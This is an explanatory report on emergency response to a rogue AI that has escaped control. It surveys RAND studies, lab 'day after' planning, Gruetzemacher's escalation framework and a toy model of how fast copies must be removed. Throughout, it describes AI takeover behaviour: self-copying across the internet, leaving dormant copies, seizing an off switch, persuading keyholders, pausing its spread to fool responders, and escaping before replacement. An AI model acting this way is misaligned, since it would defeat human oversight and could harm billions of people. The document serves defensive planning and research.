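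Vermeer thought defensive AI was more likely to work than the other two measures, but called it highly speculative. If a hunter had enough independence to beat the rogue AI, people might not be able to control it, but restricting it might make it lose. People would also want an off switch in the vermin so that they could get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. The hunter's main advantage is that its makers could openly give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered devices.

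Vermeer suggested combining the measures, for example by sending in defensive AI, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. But the measures could interfere with each other. The defensive AI would need the same networks as the copies it was chasing, so a shutdown could cut it off, and a pulse could destroy the data centres that gave it its advantage.

He concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He recommended more research and, above all, prevention. He also recommended that governments plan together before a crisis, so that many countries could act quickly within their own borders and the United States would not have to attempt something drastic everywhere at once.

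### Noticing an escape and deciding what to do

Even a good countermeasure is useless if nobody knows when to use it. In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be. Detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test. Openly available models are even harder to monitor because anyone can modify them. Companies' safety frameworks also set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

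Somani and colleagues made recommendations for each stage of an emergency:

- **Detection:** governments should agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it, and should keep track of large computing resources.
- **Escalation:** developers should decide in advance who must be told about what, and practise regularly. Governments should consider making incident reports mandatory and should protect employees who report dangers.
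- **Containment:** developers should prepare measures that are fast and flexible, and governments should help them protect their models from theft.

Most of this is ordinary emergency planning, but the escape of OpenAI's agents suggests that it could help, since the company had failed to act on earlier warnings. Somani and colleagues warned that containment may not work if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, covers early warning.

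Once a government notices an attack, it still has to work out who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that tested this. In four runs, participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council. They faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to diagnose the situation, discuss what to do and recommend a response to the president.

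Their recommendations depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, and the responses they favoured were incompatible. A threat of retaliation might deter a government but would probably have little effect on a rogue AI. If an AI were responsible, the United States would want China's help, which it could hardly ask for while preparing to retaliate against China.

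Many participants thought that present capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI really was responsible. This is weak evidence about a real escape, because the scenario's designers had decided how far the agents would spread before the players could act. The finding about attribution is stronger. The July case supports it, since neither company knew at first who was responsible. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that can better withstand an attack, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

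### What the laboratories are planning

In October 2026, several news outlets reported that AI companies were preparing for a disaster. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentioned "contingency plans" and scenarios of "a runaway AI wreaking havoc", which suggests that the companies were working out how to stop such an AI.

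The "day after" story comes from an Axios article of 9 October, Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026), whose headline is about a public revolt. According to the text reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They focused "mainly on racing to educate members of Congress" because they wanted to influence the laws that would follow. A Czech report, ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*, likewise said that the companies worried more about public anger than about the disasters themselves.

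The article therefore gives no evidence that any laboratory has a plan for recapturing an escaped AI, though some may have unpublished plans. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises, but the article does not specify whether these include an escape. Anthropic declined to comment. The article also reports that a proposal in Congress to require a kill switch on advanced AI has support from both parties and some of the industry. Experts doubted that anyone could turn off all AI systems.

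### When control is costly and when it is impossible

The most detailed public plan comes from Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) begins with the definition of loss of control from that year's International AI Safety Report: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher treats these as different problems. People need a plan for regaining control when doing so is extremely costly, but no response will help when it is impossible, so all the useful work for that case has to happen beforehand.

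He divided the costly cases into accidents and conflicts with an adversary. In an accident, no machine is trying to defeat its operators. For example, many trading programs might react to each other faster than people can intervene. Disconnecting them ends the problem, so he recommended *circuit breakers*, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

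An adversary adapts to whatever people do. Against one, Gruetzemacher recommended a ladder of increasingly severe steps, each needing approval from a higher level of authority. People would keep every step in force until they had verified that the threat was gone. He grouped the measures into three classes:

| Class | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: affects no more than one data centre | Automatic shutdown, isolation, points where a human must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, defensive AI |
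| 1: restricts important infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, division of national networks, limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
| 2: shuts down critical infrastructure widely | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production |

The July 2026 escape needed nothing beyond Class 0. Class 2 could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control permanently.

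Gruetzemacher proposed that people use a class of measures only when the incident threatens at least as much damage as the measures would cause. For Class 2 he also wanted extremely high confidence that the threat was real, and these two rules can conflict. Suppose that a power shutdown would kill 10 million people, that the machine would otherwise kill all eight billion, and that the shutdown has a one in ten chance of stopping it. On average, the shutdown saves lives if there is more than a 1.25 per cent chance that the threat is real. But if a government acted on evidence that weak, there would be no real threat about 79 times in 80, and the shutdown would kill 10 million people for nothing. He acknowledged that officials may not be able to reach high confidence quickly.

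One way to ease this conflict is to make shutdowns less deadly. He recommended preparing supplies of food, medicine and power that could survive a shutdown, partly because leaders would then be more willing to order one. He also thought that a machine might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it expected people to go through with a shutdown.

The machine would still exist after containment. Restoring the networks too early would undo the containment, and the machine might have left dormant copies behind. Gruetzemacher therefore put a separate stage, which he called threat neutralization, between containment and recovery. He thought hunter/killer AI would be more useful in this stage than during containment, because such AI cannot immediately cut off power or networks. People would also have to decide what counts as "off" before they could declare this stage over. The surest method would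 be to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected hardware, but he doubted that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher wanted experts to list every way in which an escape could become irreversible, and then close off as many as they could. For example:

- Robots could need regular cryptographic authorization from equipment that humans control, with the requirement built into the hardware.
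- Large power systems could have physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass, and more than one person could have to authenticate a restart.
- Governments could monitor equipment for making dangerous biological agents.

These safeguards, like unbreakable encryption, rely on limits that bind even a superintelligence. It would have to resort to methods such as persuading the people who hold the keys, and these can fail or expose it. The list is the weak point, as it was for Weld and Etzioni's planner, because the superintelligence may think of things the experts have not.

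Gruetzemacher's framework also leaves out detection and verification, which he considered crucial but outside its scope. He acknowledged that no country could handle a major incident without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

### How fast responders would have to work

Many of these plans assume that the machine can spread. According to ČT24, Anthropic published an article on 12 October 2026 describing how AI systems might start copying themselves unstoppably across the internet, which the company thought was only months away. However, Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called a similar warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "far-fetched".

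A simple calculation, which comes from none of these sources and uses invented figures, gives an idea of how fast responders would need to be. Suppose that the number of copies doubles every day and that responders then remove a share *r* of them. Then

copies tomorrow = copies today × 2 × (1 − *r*).

The number falls only if *r* is more than one half. Starting from 10,000 copies, the results are:

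| Share removed each day | Daily change in the number of copies | Time until one copy is left |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% more | never |
| 50% | no change | never |
| 55% | 10% fewer | 87 days |
| 60% | 20% fewer | 41 days |
| 80% | 60% fewer | 10 days |
| 90% | 80% fewer | 6 days |

Small differences in the daily removal rate matter a great deal when the rate is near one half. Removing 60 per cent of copies a day instead of 55 more than halves the time needed. Responders who can remove 60 per cent a day but start a week late face 1.28 million copies and need 63 days instead of 41.

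Slowing the spread helps as much as removing copies faster. If a partial internet shutdown made the copies double every four days instead of every day, responders would need to remove only about 16 per cent a day to start reducing their number, and removing 60 per cent a day would leave one copy after 12 days. This is a reason to consider disrupting the largest internet exchange points, even though doing so would not cut the machine off completely.

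Getting down to one copy is not enough, because that copy could start spreading again. At 60 per cent a day, responders would need about 21 more days to bring the average number of survivors down to 0.01, which means at most a 1 per cent chance that any copy is left.

The model leaves out several things. Copies could not double for long because they would run out of computers, which would help the responders. But some copies would be harder to remove than others. If responders could not reach 100 of the original 10,000 copies or any of their descendants, there would be nearly 15,000 copies after a week, even if responders removed 60 per cent of the rest every day. The model also leaves out the harm that each copy does and the harm from removing it, for example when it runs on a hospital's computers.

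Its most important omission is that the opponent can adapt. After 20 days of removing 60 per cent a day, responders would have reduced 10,000 copies to about 115. If the survivors then found a way to cut the removal rate to 40 per cent, they would number 10,000 again in less than 25 days. A superintelligence would probably adapt much sooner than day 20. It might also stop copying itself for a while to make responders think they had won.

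### Whether the plans are futile

Many people would say that emergency planning is pointless against a superintelligence, because it could study the published plans, prepare for each measure and stay hidden until people could no longer stop it. Gruetzemacher thinks emergency response has received little research partly because researchers assume such an escape would be unmanageable.

The objection is strong when the machine has already spread and prepared. Vermeer himself thought the conditions his measures depend on would be difficult to meet, which supports the objection. But the first AI to escape and resist its operators may be much weaker than a superintelligence. Responders might be able to remove its copies faster than it could make them, and a plan that would fail against a superintelligence could still prevent a catastrophe.

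Even a very capable system could be vulnerable just after its escape. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when the system is independent but still relies on computers that people can identify, and has not yet set up backup computers. Cutting the power to one building could be enough then, but might achieve nothing a month later. The sooner someone notices the escape, the more a plan can do in this period, so the detection work that Somani and colleagues recommended may be more useful than any of Vermeer's three measures.

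A superintelligence could try to avoid this period by preparing everything before it escaped, but it might not be able to wait. Gruetzemacher points out that a system that knows its developers will soon replace it may take large risks, so it might try to escape before it was ready.

The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting infrastructure even from a superintelligence. The post argues that defences that could stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against one obeying a criminal, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. Making a superintelligence obedient would not protect people from its owner. But nobody has shown that such defences would hold against a superintelligence.
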